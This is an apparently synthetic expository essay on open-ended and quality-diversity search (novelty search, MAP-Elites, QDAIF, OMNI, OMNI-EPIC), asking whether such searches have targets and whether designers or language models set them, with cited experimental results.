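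A uniform random sample is less regular than a net, because random points form clumps and leave gaps. Bowman and Grindrod think a search with an archive should therefore do better than random sampling. But both accounts predict that the finds will end up spread evenly over the reachable behaviours, and this even spread is a target, although no candidate has a fixed score.

Whether a collection is evenly spread depends on the descriptor used to compare its members. For example, a robot might be able to stop anywhere on a round floor with the exit at its centre. If the descriptor is the robot's stopping place, an even spread puts a quarter of the finds within half the radius of the exit, because that inner circle has a quarter of the area. If the descriptor is the distance from the exit, an even spread puts half of them there. The same algorithm therefore tends towards a different collection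 with each descriptor.

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) argue in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* that novelty search also leads to evolvability, which they define as the capacity to produce offspring that reach much of behaviour space and spread evenly over it. They tested this in a toy mathematical problem, in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze and with a jointed robot arm that pushes a ball. For the maze and the robot arm, they divided the space of outcomes into 2,500 cells, made 5,000 mutated copies of each individual and counted the cells these copies reached. The copies took no part in the search.

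The offspring of robots from novelty search reached more cells, and spread more evenly across them, than the offspring of robots selected at random or for closeness to a goal. This advantage lasted long after the population had reached the edges of the space. Another variant rewarded robots for landing as far as possible outside the area already explored. Those robots settled at the edges, and their offspring became less varied.

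Doncieux and colleagues explain the difference by what happens after a population reaches the edges of the behaviour space. The area it occupies fills with recent finds and loses its novelty, while areas it left some time ago become comparatively novel. A lineage survives by making long jumps between areas, so selection favours genomes in which small changes produce large changes in behaviour. Survivors under novelty search were indeed young and had landed far from their parents. Earlier studies had found poor evolvability in a maze with narrow corridors and in two-legged walking. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that most altered robots in such tasks crash or fall, so few make the jump.

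Novelty search doesn't specify evolvability as a goal, and no step computes it. Evolvability is therefore a clearer case of a target without an objective than cover is, because the novelty score roughly measures how much a candidate would add to the cover.

### Dependence on the descriptor

The choice of descriptor determines which differences count. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) measured how much this choice matters in a world simple enough to analyze. Each candidate is a point on a 100-by-100 grid. It starts in one corner, mutations move it up to three squares along each axis, and the goal is the opposite corner. When the descriptor was the point's position, novelty search needed 63,440 tests on average.

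They then folded the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, so that each square counted as the same behaviour as its mirror image. Mirror images are equally far from the goal and have equal prospects of reaching it. The average fell to 27,427 tests. When they folded the grid along the other diagonal instead, the behaviour space was the same size, but the goal counted as the same behaviour as the starting corner. Only 6 of 70 runs found the goal within two million tests.

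Irrelevant features also hurt performance. When the descriptor included three extra points unrelated to the task, 29 of 70 runs failed.

Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that a good descriptor groups candidates whose descendants have similar chances of success. They find this ironic, because a method designed to ignore the goal then relies on knowledge about the goal, and they suspect that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the problem. They allow that the experimenter needs to know less than someone who designs a score, because it is enough to know which features matter without knowing which values are good. Even choosing the features can be difficult. In most of their mazes, the robot's final position was at least as good a descriptor as eight positions along its route, but in a star-shaped maze it was much worse, and they could only speculate about why.

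Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, raise this dependence as a general objection. They quote Lehman and Stanley's advice that the novelty measure "must be fitted to the domain", and argue that if experimenters follow it, nobody can separate what the algorithm achieves from what its user believed about the problem. They also consider a more general descriptor, which records what an agent does in each of a fixed set of situations. But somebody still has to choose the situations and their weights, and two agents may count as different because of a situation that neither ever encounters.

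The objection also limits Wiegand's claim. Novelty search may improve the archive, but only by a measure set outside the search.

### Comparison with random sampling

Some researchers now measure exploration with a quantity similar to cover. *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* (2025) uses *threshold coverage*, the volume of behaviour space within a distance ε of at least one find. Like cover, it can never get worse when a find is added. Random search improves it too, so a rising figure is no evidence of optimization. The relevant comparison is with what chance would have produced, which is also the comparison behind bits of optimization.

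Novelty search can outperform random search when judged by what it aims for, which is spread through the behaviour space. *A substrate-independent framework to characterize reservoir computers* (2019) applied it to networks that process signals through largely fixed random connections. With the same number of tests, novelty search spread further than random search along every dimension of the behaviour space, for all four network sizes from 25 to 200 nodes.

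Whether people find the results interesting is a separate question. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (Mattson, Clark and Brown, 2023) compared novelty search with random sampling as ways to find interesting group behaviours in simulated swarms of 24 robots. Each robot belongs to one of two types and has a sensor that detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. Each method produced 5,000 swarms. A program sorted each collection into 20 clusters and picked the most central swarm from each cluster. The researchers then counted the distinct, interesting behaviours among those 20 swarms.

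They used three descriptors. Two of them are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image of the robots' paths. The ranges below cover the averages for different clustering methods, and for descriptors that distinguished the two types of robot as well as those that didn't.

| Descriptor | Behaviours found by novelty search | Behaviours found by random sampling |
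|---|---|---|
| Hand-made measures, such as average speed and scatter | 7.7 to 8.7 | 5.7 to 7.3 |
| Embedding from a network trained on swarms | 6.7 to 8.0 | 6.3 to 8.0 |
| Embedding from ResNet18, a general image classifier | 4.0 to 5.7 | 7.0 to 8.7 |

Novelty search beat random sampling when it used measures that people had designed for swarms, roughly tied with it when it used an embedding trained on swarms, and lost every time when it used a general embedding. With ResNet18, the researchers found 61 to 72 per cent of the swarms from novelty search uninteresting, compared with 27 per cent of those from random sampling. Mattson and colleagues infer that the search concentrated on swarms that differ in the embedding but look like aimless motion to a person. If so, selection was working as designed, and a more effective search would have produced an even larger share of uninteresting swarms.

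The counts are averages of three trials and depend on the researchers' own judgement of what is interesting. The clustering step seems to have discarded much of what novelty search found. A person who instead looked at the three most novel swarms of each generation, 150 in all, found 16.7 behaviours on average, compared with about 12 among 150 random swarms.

### Unbounded spaces and a score that keeps changing

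Defenders of novelty search can answer that an archive fills up only if the space is bounded. An endless plane always has room for another member, so there is no finished net to approach. Bowman and Grindrod grew an archive of 3,000 points on such a plane. Its growth slowed because randomly chosen parents were increasingly likely to come from the interior, but it did not stop. They conclude that a search of an unbounded space has to trade density against reach, and that the right balance depends on what the searcher wants. Evolvability doesn't need a boundary either. Doncieux and colleagues cite 2013 work by Lehman and Stanley in which evolvable lineages spread in unbounded spaces simply because they found more empty niches than their competitors.

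The drawback of this answer is that novelty search rarely solved the hard maze once Lehman and Stanley had removed two of its outer walls. They later proposed giving a novelty score of zero to any candidate that fails some minimum standard. Kistemaker and Whiteson point out that this uses knowledge of the task to shrink the behaviour space. The method's best results therefore come from the kind of space that the archive can fill, which is also where Wiegand's description fits the method best.

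The defenders' other answer is that the score keeps changing. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx accept that the usual picture of a search climbing a landscape of peaks fails over a whole run, even if it holds within one generation. But the score for each addition can change while the aim for the collection stays fixed. For example, a city that wants every house within five minutes of a fire station will value a site highly until it builds a station next door, which lowers the site's value without changing the city's aim.

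Doncieux and colleagues tested whether evolvability depends on updating the set of individuals that novelty is measured against. They ran novelty search for a while, saved the archive and population as a fixed comparison set, and restarted with random individuals. Evolvability stayed low when they scored novelty against the fixed set, but soon recovered when the set kept updating. The fire-station analogy is consistent with this result, since a city that stopped recording its new stations would keep building on the same sites. The analogy fits less well with the populations that kept moving after they had reached every part of the maze they could reach. A city would stop building once every house had a station nearby, but novelty search kept selecting for long jumps when there was almost nothing left to cover.

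## The case that the target is the designer's: MAP-Elites with language models

Wiegand's claim that novelty search improves its archive holds only for a measure that comes from outside the search. In MAP-Elites, that measure comes from a person, who chooses the axes of the grid, the borders between its cells and the quality measure. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) describes the axes as "set by expert users". On this view, the target belongs to whoever made those choices, even if a language model writes every candidate.

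Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, express the aim of such a search as a formula. They write J(x) for the quality of a candidate x and divide the possible descriptors into cells C₁ to Cₛ. The aim is then

J* = (best J in C₁) + (best J in C₂) + … + (best J in Cₛ)

which is the highest QD score that any archive could have. Suppose the fastest possible robots in the four cells of the earlier example have speeds of 9, 6, 4 and 3. Then J* is 22, and it was already 22 before the program made its first mutation. A better way of altering robots may bring the archive closer to 22, but the person who chose speed, height and weight has already settled what a perfect archive would contain.

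The weak point of the argument is that real runs usually fall short of a perfect archive. A search's target also depends on which cells the mutations can reach and which candidates the quality measure overrates. Both can change when a language model performs part of the search.

### Walking robots written as code

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) used a language model only for the mutation step. Earlier systems for evolving programs had mostly changed them at random, which tends to break code. This model had instead learned from changes programmers had made to code on GitHub, each with a short message describing the change. Given some code and a message, the model predicts a matching change. During the search, the message was always one of three general phrases, such as "Small change to make_walker function". In a side test on a short function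 with five planted bugs, random mutation never repaired all five at once in 100,000 attempts, but the model sometimes did.

The main experiment used Sodarace, a simulated two-dimensional world of robots made from point masses joined by springs, some of which stretch and shrink rhythmically. Each candidate was a Python program that builds a robot. The grid's axes were the robot's height, width and mass, each divided into 12 steps, for 1,728 cells. Quality was the distance the robot travelled over flat ground in a fixed time. The researchers ran three searches from each of four hand-written starting programs, and each search tested 1,024,000 changes. Nearly all the starting programs led to a well-filled grid, although one that built robots from squares took longer.

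Lehman and colleagues used the archive to train further language models. They first retrained the mutation model on changes that had produced programs accepted into the grid, which raised the QD score. From nine searches with the retrained model, they collected every program that had ever entered the grid and whose robot travelled at least half as far as the best one for its cell, about 280,000 programs in all. Language models trained on this collection wrote new robots roughly as varied and fast as those in it. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write a robot suited to a given terrain, such as a tunnel or a bumpy floor. This worked, although the training was sometimes unstable.

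This experiment fits the view that the target is the designer's well. The mutation model had not been trained on Sodarace robots, so it was very unlikely to favour a particular kind. It did affect which robots were easy to reach, because its changes worked better when the commands for building a robot looked like ordinary Python. But people chose the grid and the measure of success.

Even so, the measure the researchers wrote down, distance travelled on flat ground, differed from what they wanted. One starting program arranged the masses in a circle, and its descendants scored well on both quality and variety. But many of them moved chaotically, in ways that seemed to work only on flat ground, so the researchers manually excluded these runs from the training collection.

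The axes also determined which differences between robots the program could preserve. Preliminary runs produced robots that included a wheel, a galloper and a runner. The grid had no axis for gait, so if a wheel and a galloper had the same height, width and mass, the program would keep only the one that travelled farther.

### Measuring stories with a language model

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues describe a method, QDAIF, that uses language models both to write texts and to evaluate them. The program starts from three hand-written examples. It prompts a model with a few texts from the archive, and the model writes another of the same kind. A second model then rates the new text. The program calculates both the text's quality and its place on an axis from the probabilities of the second model's answers, so an opinion can fall anywhere between negative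 and positive.

The researchers made the cells uneven because equal steps in probability did not match equal steps in how a text reads. One cell covers probabilities from 0.2 to 0.5, while another covers only 0.995 to 1. With 20 equal cells, every text above 0.95 would compete for one cell. The researchers read texts and judged that the uneven cells better matched people's sense of difference. In effect, they decided how much of the archive to give to strongly worded texts.

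The researchers used QDAIF to generate opinions about eating vegetables, with one axis from negative to positive, and short stories about a spy and a politician. For the stories, the axis ran from horror to romance or from a tragic ending to a happy one, and a harder version used both axes at once. They ran each task for 2,000 iterations with each of five random seeds. QDAIF had a higher QD score than all four simpler methods in the main comparison. With both story axes, it averaged about 84 out of a possible 100.

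Language models calculated those scores along the same axes that had guided the search, which gave QDAIF an advantage. Still, two further comparisons show that general variety was a poor substitute for variety along the axes the designers had chosen. A search that kept texts whose wording differed enough from earlier ones had low QD scores. A form of novelty search along the designers' two story axes ignored quality altogether, yet it had a higher QD score than a search that selected for quality alone.

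For each topic and method, two people also read the same five texts without knowing where they came from, rated each from 1 to 5 and assigned it to a category, such as horror, romance or neither. The human QD score is the sum of the average ratings for the categories found, scaled to a maximum of 1. The simplest comparison method repeatedly gave the model the three hand-written examples in a fixed order, and another shuffled their order.

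| Texts | Fixed prompt | Shuffled prompt | QDAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 1.000 | 0.728 | 0.617 |
| Stories, by genre | 0.650 | 0.861 | 0.767 |
| Stories, by ending | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0.933 |
| Average human QD score | 0.767 | 0.696 | 0.772 |
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.133 | 3.500 | 3.900 |

QDAIF and the fixed prompt are nearly tied on the average human QD score, and people rated the fixed prompt's texts higher. The individual rows vary too much to show which method is better. Shuffling the examples raised the score for genre from 0.650 to 0.861, above QDAIF's, but lowered the score for endings. Each figure is based on five texts, so differences of this size may be chance. These ratings don't show that the search produces better collections than asking the model repeatedly.

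They give better support for using a model to sort texts. The model put a text in the same category as a human rater 73 per cent of the time, the same rate at which two raters agreed with each other. All the raters were co-authors of the paper or selected colleagues. Such raters can reasonably judge whether the model applies the designers' axes as intended, but their agreement is much weaker evidence of what other readers would find good or different.

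A final experiment used GPT-4 to write, sort and rate poems. The grid had 25 cells, combining five genres (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn) with five tones, such as dark or romantic. Poems were rated from 1 to 10, so the maximum total score was 250. After 200 iterations, QDAIF scored 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance and 99 for repeated rewriting of a single starting poem. QDAIF prompted GPT-4 to write a poem in a different genre and tone from the parent's, without specifying which. The search left some cells empty, including limericks.

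The researchers then named a randomly chosen genre and tone in each rewriting prompt, much as Lim and colleagues put a target descriptor in theirs. The search now covered the grid better, but its QD score was only about as high as that of a method that asked for each combination directly, without evolution. (With an older version of GPT-4, the evolving method did better.) This supports the case that the target is the designer's, because telling the model what the designer wanted accounted for most of the search's success. It also limits that case, because without those instructions the search tended towards the kinds of poem GPT-4 was inclined to write, even though the grid had room for others.

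### What the axes leave out

MAP-Elites rewards variety only along the chosen axes. In one run, Bradley and colleagues used an axis from a heroic spy to a heroic politician. Many of the resulting stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other. A writer with that premise would naturally care about their relationship, but the axis did not cover it. Similarly, a search between horror and romance does not reward using both first-person and third-person narration.

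A narrow grid can be useful when the designer wants to know about exactly the features it covers. In *Diverse Prompts*, Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025) mapped prompts for language models by the number of worked examples and the number of reasoning steps requested. Quality was the share of test questions that the model answered correctly. Grammar rules and random changes, rather than a language model, produced the prompts. In 21 of 28 combinations of model and task, MAP-Elites filled more than 60 per cent of the grid with prompts that scored above 55 per cent, while random sampling did so in 6. On a logical deduction task, though, both methods found such prompts in only a fifth of the cells, and none of those prompts contained examples. The empty cells were informative because Santos and colleagues wanted to know how examples affect accuracy. The map can't show whether politeness or sentence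 length also matters.

### Axes from other people, or from a model

A designer who can't name the important differences may still recognize them. Ding and colleagues therefore learn the axes from comparisons. A person sees three candidates and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. The program starts from a long list of features for each candidate and learns how to combine them into a few numbers, which become the axes. If the person says the second is more similar, the training penalty is

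L = max(0, m + D₁₂ − D₁₃)

where D₁₂ and D₁₃ are the distances from the first candidate to the second and third, and m is a margin fixed in advance. With m = 1, D₁₂ = 2 and D₁₃ = 2.5, the penalty is 0.5. Training adjusts the axes until the third candidate is at least 1 farther away than the second, when the penalty reaches zero.

Early candidates are often poor, so comparisons between them may be a poor guide to the better ones that come later. The method therefore collects new judgements during the search, adjusts the axes and sorts the existing candidates again. This changes J* during the search, so the perfect archive is no longer fixed before it starts. On robotics and maze tasks, the learned axes did about as well as hand-made ones and better than axes derived automatically from the data. In a user study, people preferred the method's generated images to those of the comparison method.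 *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise reports that axes learned from people's answers made the final collections more varied by human standards than axes derived from data alone did.

Learned axes shift part of the choice from the designer to the people who make the comparisons. The designer still chooses those people, the number of axes and the quality measure. Ding and colleagues add that an AI system could also make the comparisons, and its similarity judgments would then shape the grid.

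Bradley and colleagues propose that a language model could also suggest the axes. Their test only involved adding one of their two story axes halfway through a run. The final QD score was close to that of a search that had used both axes from the start. This makes the idea practical, but it doesn't show whether a model would suggest axes that people care about.

Garrabé and colleagues had GPT-4o produce descriptors for the motions of robot arms. Each descriptor paired one of four moments in a motion, such as the first contact with a mug, with one of four quantities, such as the position of the gripper. This gave up to 16 descriptors, each with its own grid. The program tried to place every new motion in all the grids and drew parents from all of them. The researchers compared this with ordinary MAP-Elites, using a descriptor, a quality measure and a test of success written by experts. They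 also counted how many of the experts' cells the GPT-4o version had filled, although GPT-4o had not been given those cells.

| Task | Successful motions, experts' version | Successful motions, model's version | Experts' cells filled, model's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 6 | 403 | 376 |
| Open a drawer | 113 | 2,720 | 334 |
| Turn on a hot tap | 85 | 13,492 | 85 |
| Slide a mug | 110 | 85,518 | 141 |

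The figures are rounded averages over five attempts. The second column is slightly unfair to the experts' version, because its single grid holds at most one motion per cell. The last column is a better comparison, since the experts' version filled one of its own cells for each successful motion. In that column, the model's version was ahead on three tasks and tied on the fourth.

The advantage may come from having many grids rather than from the model's choice of axes. When the model wrote only one descriptor, it filled 97 of the experts' cells on the drawer task, fewer than the experts' own 113. Nobody tested several expert-written descriptors together.

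Garrabé and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two uses of a descriptor axis. Some axes capture differences that matter to the user, such as how far the hot tap ends up open. Others drive the search, because they are easy to fill and lead to successful motions early on. The experts had mostly written axes of the first type, while the model tended to write the second. An axis that drives the search need not be part of anyone's target, so choosing the axes amounts to choosing the target only when someone wants the variety for its own sake. In this experiment, the user still named the task, and experts decided afterwards what counted as success and as a useful difference.

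### Newer systems without a fixed score or grid

The formula for J* assumes that a candidate's quality stays the same. In Röpke and colleagues' system for evolving mathematics problems, quality is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the model in training solves the problem. When the model goes from solving a problem half the time to nine times out of ten, the same problem's quality falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The program therefore lowers stored scores over time and measures each problem again when it comes up in training. Because the best problem for each setting changes as the model learns, the search has no objective in the strict sense of a score that each candidate keeps. But the designers still fixed the rule for quality and the list of settings.

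Training on the evolved problems raised the model's accuracy from 88.0 to 94.1 per cent on a test made from the same kinds of school problem, and from 77.4 to about 84 per cent on a harder version with an extra clause. Using the same archive without any rewriting by the model reduced accuracy on the harder version to 64.2 per cent. Gains on a different collection of competition-style problems were small enough to be due to chance.

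The researchers checked the problems with GPT-5-mini and found that 22 per cent were invalid when the untrained model changed only the setting, and 44 per cent when it could also change the mathematics. They had expected the quality rule to filter out invalid problems, because a model should almost never give the recorded answer to one. This held for the untrained model, but after training, problems with higher quality scores were more likely to be invalid. The researchers suspect that the model had become so good that it struggled to write problems that were both correct and hard for it.

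This is a more serious difficulty for the designer's case than an empty cell. Röpke and colleagues wanted problems that a model could learn from, but the rule they wrote as a proxy for this increasingly favoured problems they did not want. A designer who chooses the quality measure chooses what the search rewards, but whether the search tends towards what the designer had in mind depends on how well the measure continues to match it.

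*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) drops the grid. The system recommends items from a fixed list, such as companies that Disney might buy, and writes a reason for each. The same company may appear with several different reasons. A formula that weighs likely quality against variety picks the next item, and Claude Sonnet 5 or a smaller model writes the reason, with a few earlier recommendations as examples. The program then finds the three most similar entries in the archive, and GPT-5.6 judges whether the new recommendation is novel compared with them. If it is, it enters the archive regardless of quality. If not, it must beat its nearest neighbour in a comparison where the judge isn't told which of the two is new.

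Here the designers supply a profile of the company or reader who will use the recommendations, and GPT-5.6 judges what is new for that user without a preset list of which differences count. The archive has no set number of cells, so its size also depends on GPT-5.6's standard. After 1,000 recommendations each, the full system's archives ranged from 54 entries for one product's potential customers to 789 for research papers relevant to a start-up. The designers keep a little control by choosing the similarity measure, which determines the three entries shown to GPT-5.6.

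For Disney, the full system ended with 214 recommendations and an average quality of 2.91 out of 10, compared with 85 and 2.40 for a version that picked companies at random and showed the model no earlier examples. A model assigned these quality scores, but for children's books Ishida and colleagues could use real readers' star ratings. The full system's archives were again larger, but their average ratings were no better. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the reasons, the averages were 4.15 stars against 4.17 for one reader and 4.12 against 4.19 for another. Those ratings also measure only how much the readers liked the books, not whether a real reader would find the reasons interesting or agree that two of them are different.

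### When variety serves a fixed score

Other systems use the same kind of archive to reach a high score. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, the user supplies a program that scores each candidate solution. Language models rewrite the candidates, and an archive based partly on MAP-Elites keeps a varied set of them for further rewriting. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the established method. A method that needs 60 may stay in such an archive for a while, but only because it might lead to a better one. To reach a high score with fewer tests, ShinkaEvolve, a 2025 system from Sakana AI, rejects programs without testing them if they are too similar to earlier ones.

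*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that designs what a learning agent can observe and how it earns rewards. The axes of its grid are the number of observed features and the number of elements in the reward code. The researchers added the grid to keep the search from repeatedly refining one design. They also divide the archive into several groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best designs. With only 30 candidates per run, about 15 to 20 cells fill up.

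One way to tell the two uses apart is to ask what the user would lose if only the highest-scoring candidate were kept. A user of AlphaEvolve who wanted the fastest algorithm would lose very little, while a user of QDAIF who wanted stories of every kind would lose nearly the whole result. A person has set the target in both cases, but with AlphaEvolve the target is the score alone. People designing rewards for a learning agent don't need both a long and a short piece of code, so the second axis of that grid could be replaced by any other that helps the search progress.

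## The case that a language model can supply human interests: OMNI and OMNI-EPIC

A designer can only define axes for differences that someone can name in advance. OMNI, a 2023 method for training software agents, removes this requirement by asking a language model which tasks are worth learning. The OMNI paper argues that such a model has learned from human writing what people generally find interesting. If so, a search guided by the model's judgement pursues those interests, including ones that no designer could have expressed as a score.

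### What hand-written measures miss

Zhang and colleagues argue in *OMNI* that formulas for interestingness reward the wrong things. A search that rewards novelty can produce endless trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. A search that favours tasks the agent is getting better at avoids those that are too easy or too hard, but it can still spend forever on small variations. Their example is an agent that keeps rearranging silverware because it can learn each new arrangement, even though hardly any are worth learning.

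Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, review the known formulas and find similar faults. An agent that seeks what it has seen least eventually visits everything equally often and then stops learning. When there is too much to visit, rarity depends on which things the program treats as the same, which is the descriptor problem again. An agent that seeks what it predicts badly can get stuck watching television static. Measuring how much the agent has learned avoids this, but the program can take that measurement only after the training, and it needs the result beforehand.

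A language model may be able to predict what people will find interesting. People often write about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on their writing should have learned much of what separates the two, including the part nobody can define. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this difficulty of definition with the phrase "I know it when I see it," which US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart wrote about obscenity.

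The argument also assumes that a short prompt brings out this human standard rather than some other pattern in the model, and that the standard suits the learner. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt the second assumption. They accept that OMNI has worked in practice, but point out that what helps a person learn might not help an artificial agent, which is built differently and knows different things. Zhang and colleagues encountered an example of this themselves in an experiment with synonyms.

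### How OMNI chooses what to practise

OMNI trains one agent on many tasks. The agent receives a task, such as "collect wood", and its view of the world, and earns a reward for completing the task. At regular intervals, the program measures the agent's success rate on every task and works out how often the agent should practise each one.

OMNI begins with learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. Zhang and colleagues adapted the calculation from a 2021 training method for Minecraft and added a correction for luck. If random actions complete a task in a fraction r of attempts and the agent completes it in a fraction s, the corrected success rate is (s − r)/(1 − r). For example, if random actions succeed in 20 per cent of attempts and the agent in 60 per cent, the corrected rate is 0.5.

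The program keeps two moving averages of the corrected rate for each task, a quick one and a slow one:

new quick average = 0.1 × latest rate + 0.9 × old quick average

new slow average = 0.1 × new quick average + 0.9 × old slow average

Suppose an agent has always failed at a task, so both averages are zero, and then scores 0.5. The quick average becomes 0.05 and the slow one 0.005. If the success rate then settles at any level, the slow average catches up and the gap closes. A task therefore loses priority once the agent's results stop changing, whether the agent has mastered it or fails every time.

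Before comparing the averages, the program passes both through a function that stretches the low end of the scale:

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

This turns 0.05 into 0.32 and 0.005 into 0.04, for a learning progress of 0.28. An equal gap near the top of the scale, between 0.905 and 0.95, would give less than 0.006. So first successes at a hard task raise learning progress far more than final improvements on an easy one. Learning progress is the absolute difference, so a task that the agent is forgetting also gets more practice.

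The model of interestingness then sorts the tasks. The program moves the task with the highest success rate into a set of interesting tasks and prompts the language model to identify which remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can already do this one. It sets those aside and repeats the process with the rest until every task is sorted. In a game about gathering materials, "collect wood" might go in first. The model then marks "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood" as boring, and the next task to enter might be "place table". The program never prompts the model to rank tasks by importance. A task counts as interesting here if the model never judges it too similar to one already in the set.

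Finally, the program multiplies the practice weight of every boring task by 0.001. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all had equal learning progress, the interesting ones would get 15/105, or 14 per cent, of the practice without this factor, and 15/15.09, or over 99 per cent, with it.

### Results in three simulated worlds

Those are the numbers of learnable tasks in the main experiment, which uses Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. A player gathers materials and builds tools, and most tools require earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues kept the 15 of Crafter's 22 tasks that don't involve survival and called them interesting. They added 90 boring tasks and 1,023 "extremely challenging" ones as distractions. The boring tasks require several of something instead of one, and the program recorded every attempt at the challenging ones as a failure. GPT-3 was the model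 of interestingness.

BabyAI is a grid of small rooms with balls, boxes, keys and doors. It has 1,364 tasks, each a chain of one to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. In this environment, GPT-4 judged which tasks were interesting.

AI2-THOR is a realistic simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed them. Given what the agent could and could not do, it suggested three tasks at a time, each in words and in a code that let the program check for success. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't pick up the apple. GPT-4 suggested picking up the knife, slicing the potato with it, and finding the coffee machine.

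In each world, the researchers compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with choosing them by learning progress alone. The figures are the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned when its success rate reaches 20 per cent in the first two worlds and 60 per cent in the kitchen.

| World | Tasks available | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
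| Crafter, all tasks | 1,128 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | unlimited | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The Crafter result is more convincing than one might expect from a test in which the experimenters chose the interesting tasks, because OMNI came out ahead even when every task counted equally. The researchers had labelled boring at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OMNI's agent learned. An agent that has to gather a lot of wood for its tools, for example, learns to collect five pieces on the way. In BabyAI the gain is real but small. The average success rate over all tasks was 0.75 per cent with OMNI and 0.59 per cent with learning progress alone.

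Zhang and colleagues also built an "oracle", a hand-written list that gave full weight to the tasks they considered interesting and a weight of 0.001 to the rest. The interesting tasks were the 15 original tasks in Crafter and the single-instruction tasks in BabyAI. Agents trained with the language model did about as well as agents trained with the oracle, and the researchers conclude that the model captures key aspects of what people find interesting.

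### Who decided what was boring

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The oracle contains only the researchers' opinion of which tasks help an agent in these particular worlds. GPT-3's prompt also supplies much of the answer. The first of its three worked examples states that the agent can collect wood and that "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" are therefore uninteresting. The BabyAI prompt likewise explains that recombining familiar actions is boring. A model can extend such examples correctly by applying the researchers' rule, whether or not it knows what people find interesting.

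Zhang and colleagues tested whether a simpler method could replace GPT-3. They embedded each task description, clustered similar embeddings, and treated every further task in a familiar cluster as boring. This method did as well as GPT-3 when the only boring tasks were numerical repeats. That was the case in the main Crafter setting, so embedding distance could have been enough there.

GPT-3 clearly outperformed the embeddings once the researchers added compound tasks such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". A compound task has a longer and more unusual description, so its embedding looks new, but GPT-3 could take into account that an agent able to do both parts has little left to learn. Agents trained using GPT-3 learned 96 tasks after 30 million steps, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle. This is the paper's best evidence that a language model supplies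 something a fixed measure of difference lacks.

The synonym experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers added tasks that differ only in wording, such as "gather wood" and "collect wood". They describe these as another kind of boring task, but the oracle in this experiment counts them as interesting because the agent knows no English. It receives each task as an unordered set of words and has to learn by practice that "gather" means the same as "collect". GPT-3 marked the synonyms as boring, and the agents then learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 with learning progress alone and well short of the oracle's 389. After the researchers added to the prompt that the agent had no knowledge of language, GPT-3 changed its answers and the agents learned 393.

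Most people would surely have given GPT-3's first answer. Someone who can collect wood gains nothing from being told to gather it. So the human judgement was the wrong one for this learner, just as Herrmann and Schmidhuber's objection would predict, and the people who designed the experiment had to step in and correct it. (In a preliminary trial, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also changed their answers after analysing the agent's success rates on synonymous tasks, so a person may not always have to.)

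The kitchen result has a different weakness, which is that the researchers tested each method only on tasks it had sampled, because nobody could test an agent on infinitely many tasks. OMNI's agents were tested on GPT-4's suggestions, some as simple as finding a coffee machine. The other two methods drew random tasks with up to ten stages, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. The score of 13 against 2 shows that GPT-4 proposes tasks an agent can learn, which is useful, but a method that proposed only finding one object after another might have scored well too. A fairer control would have drawn random tasks as short as GPT-4's.

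### How OMNI-EPIC writes its own tasks

GPT-4 could only combine objects and states that the kitchen simulator already offered. In OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor and colleagues presented in 2024, language models also write the environment, as code for a physics simulator. In principle, the search can then reach any task that can be simulated. It can also reach more pointless tasks, such as kicking a ball into a goal at endless slightly different positions, so it depends more heavily on its standard for what is interesting.

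The archive starts with three human-written tasks: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal. Each cycle has six steps.

1. The program picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, up to five that a robot has learned and five at which one has failed.
2. Claude 3 Opus reads these and describes a new task in words.
3. The same model turns the description into code, which sets out the scene, how its parts move, what earns a reward, when an attempt ends and what counts as success. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
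4. GPT-4o compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. If not, the program drops it.
5. A robot trains on the task for two million time steps. It starts with the skills of a robot that has already learned the most similar task.
6. The success function from step 3 decides whether the robot has learned the task. After a failure, a model can revise the code once. If the robot fails again, the task enters the archive as a failure.

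Claude receives lists of the tasks robots have and have not learned, with an instruction to propose one within reach. This replaces the calculation of learning progress from moving averages. The standard of interest is also looser than in the Crafter experiment. A task passes GPT-4o's check if it meets any one of these criteria: it is new; creative or surprising; fun to watch; harder than what the robot can do; or useful according to humans. The designers wrote the criteria but left the models to interpret them.

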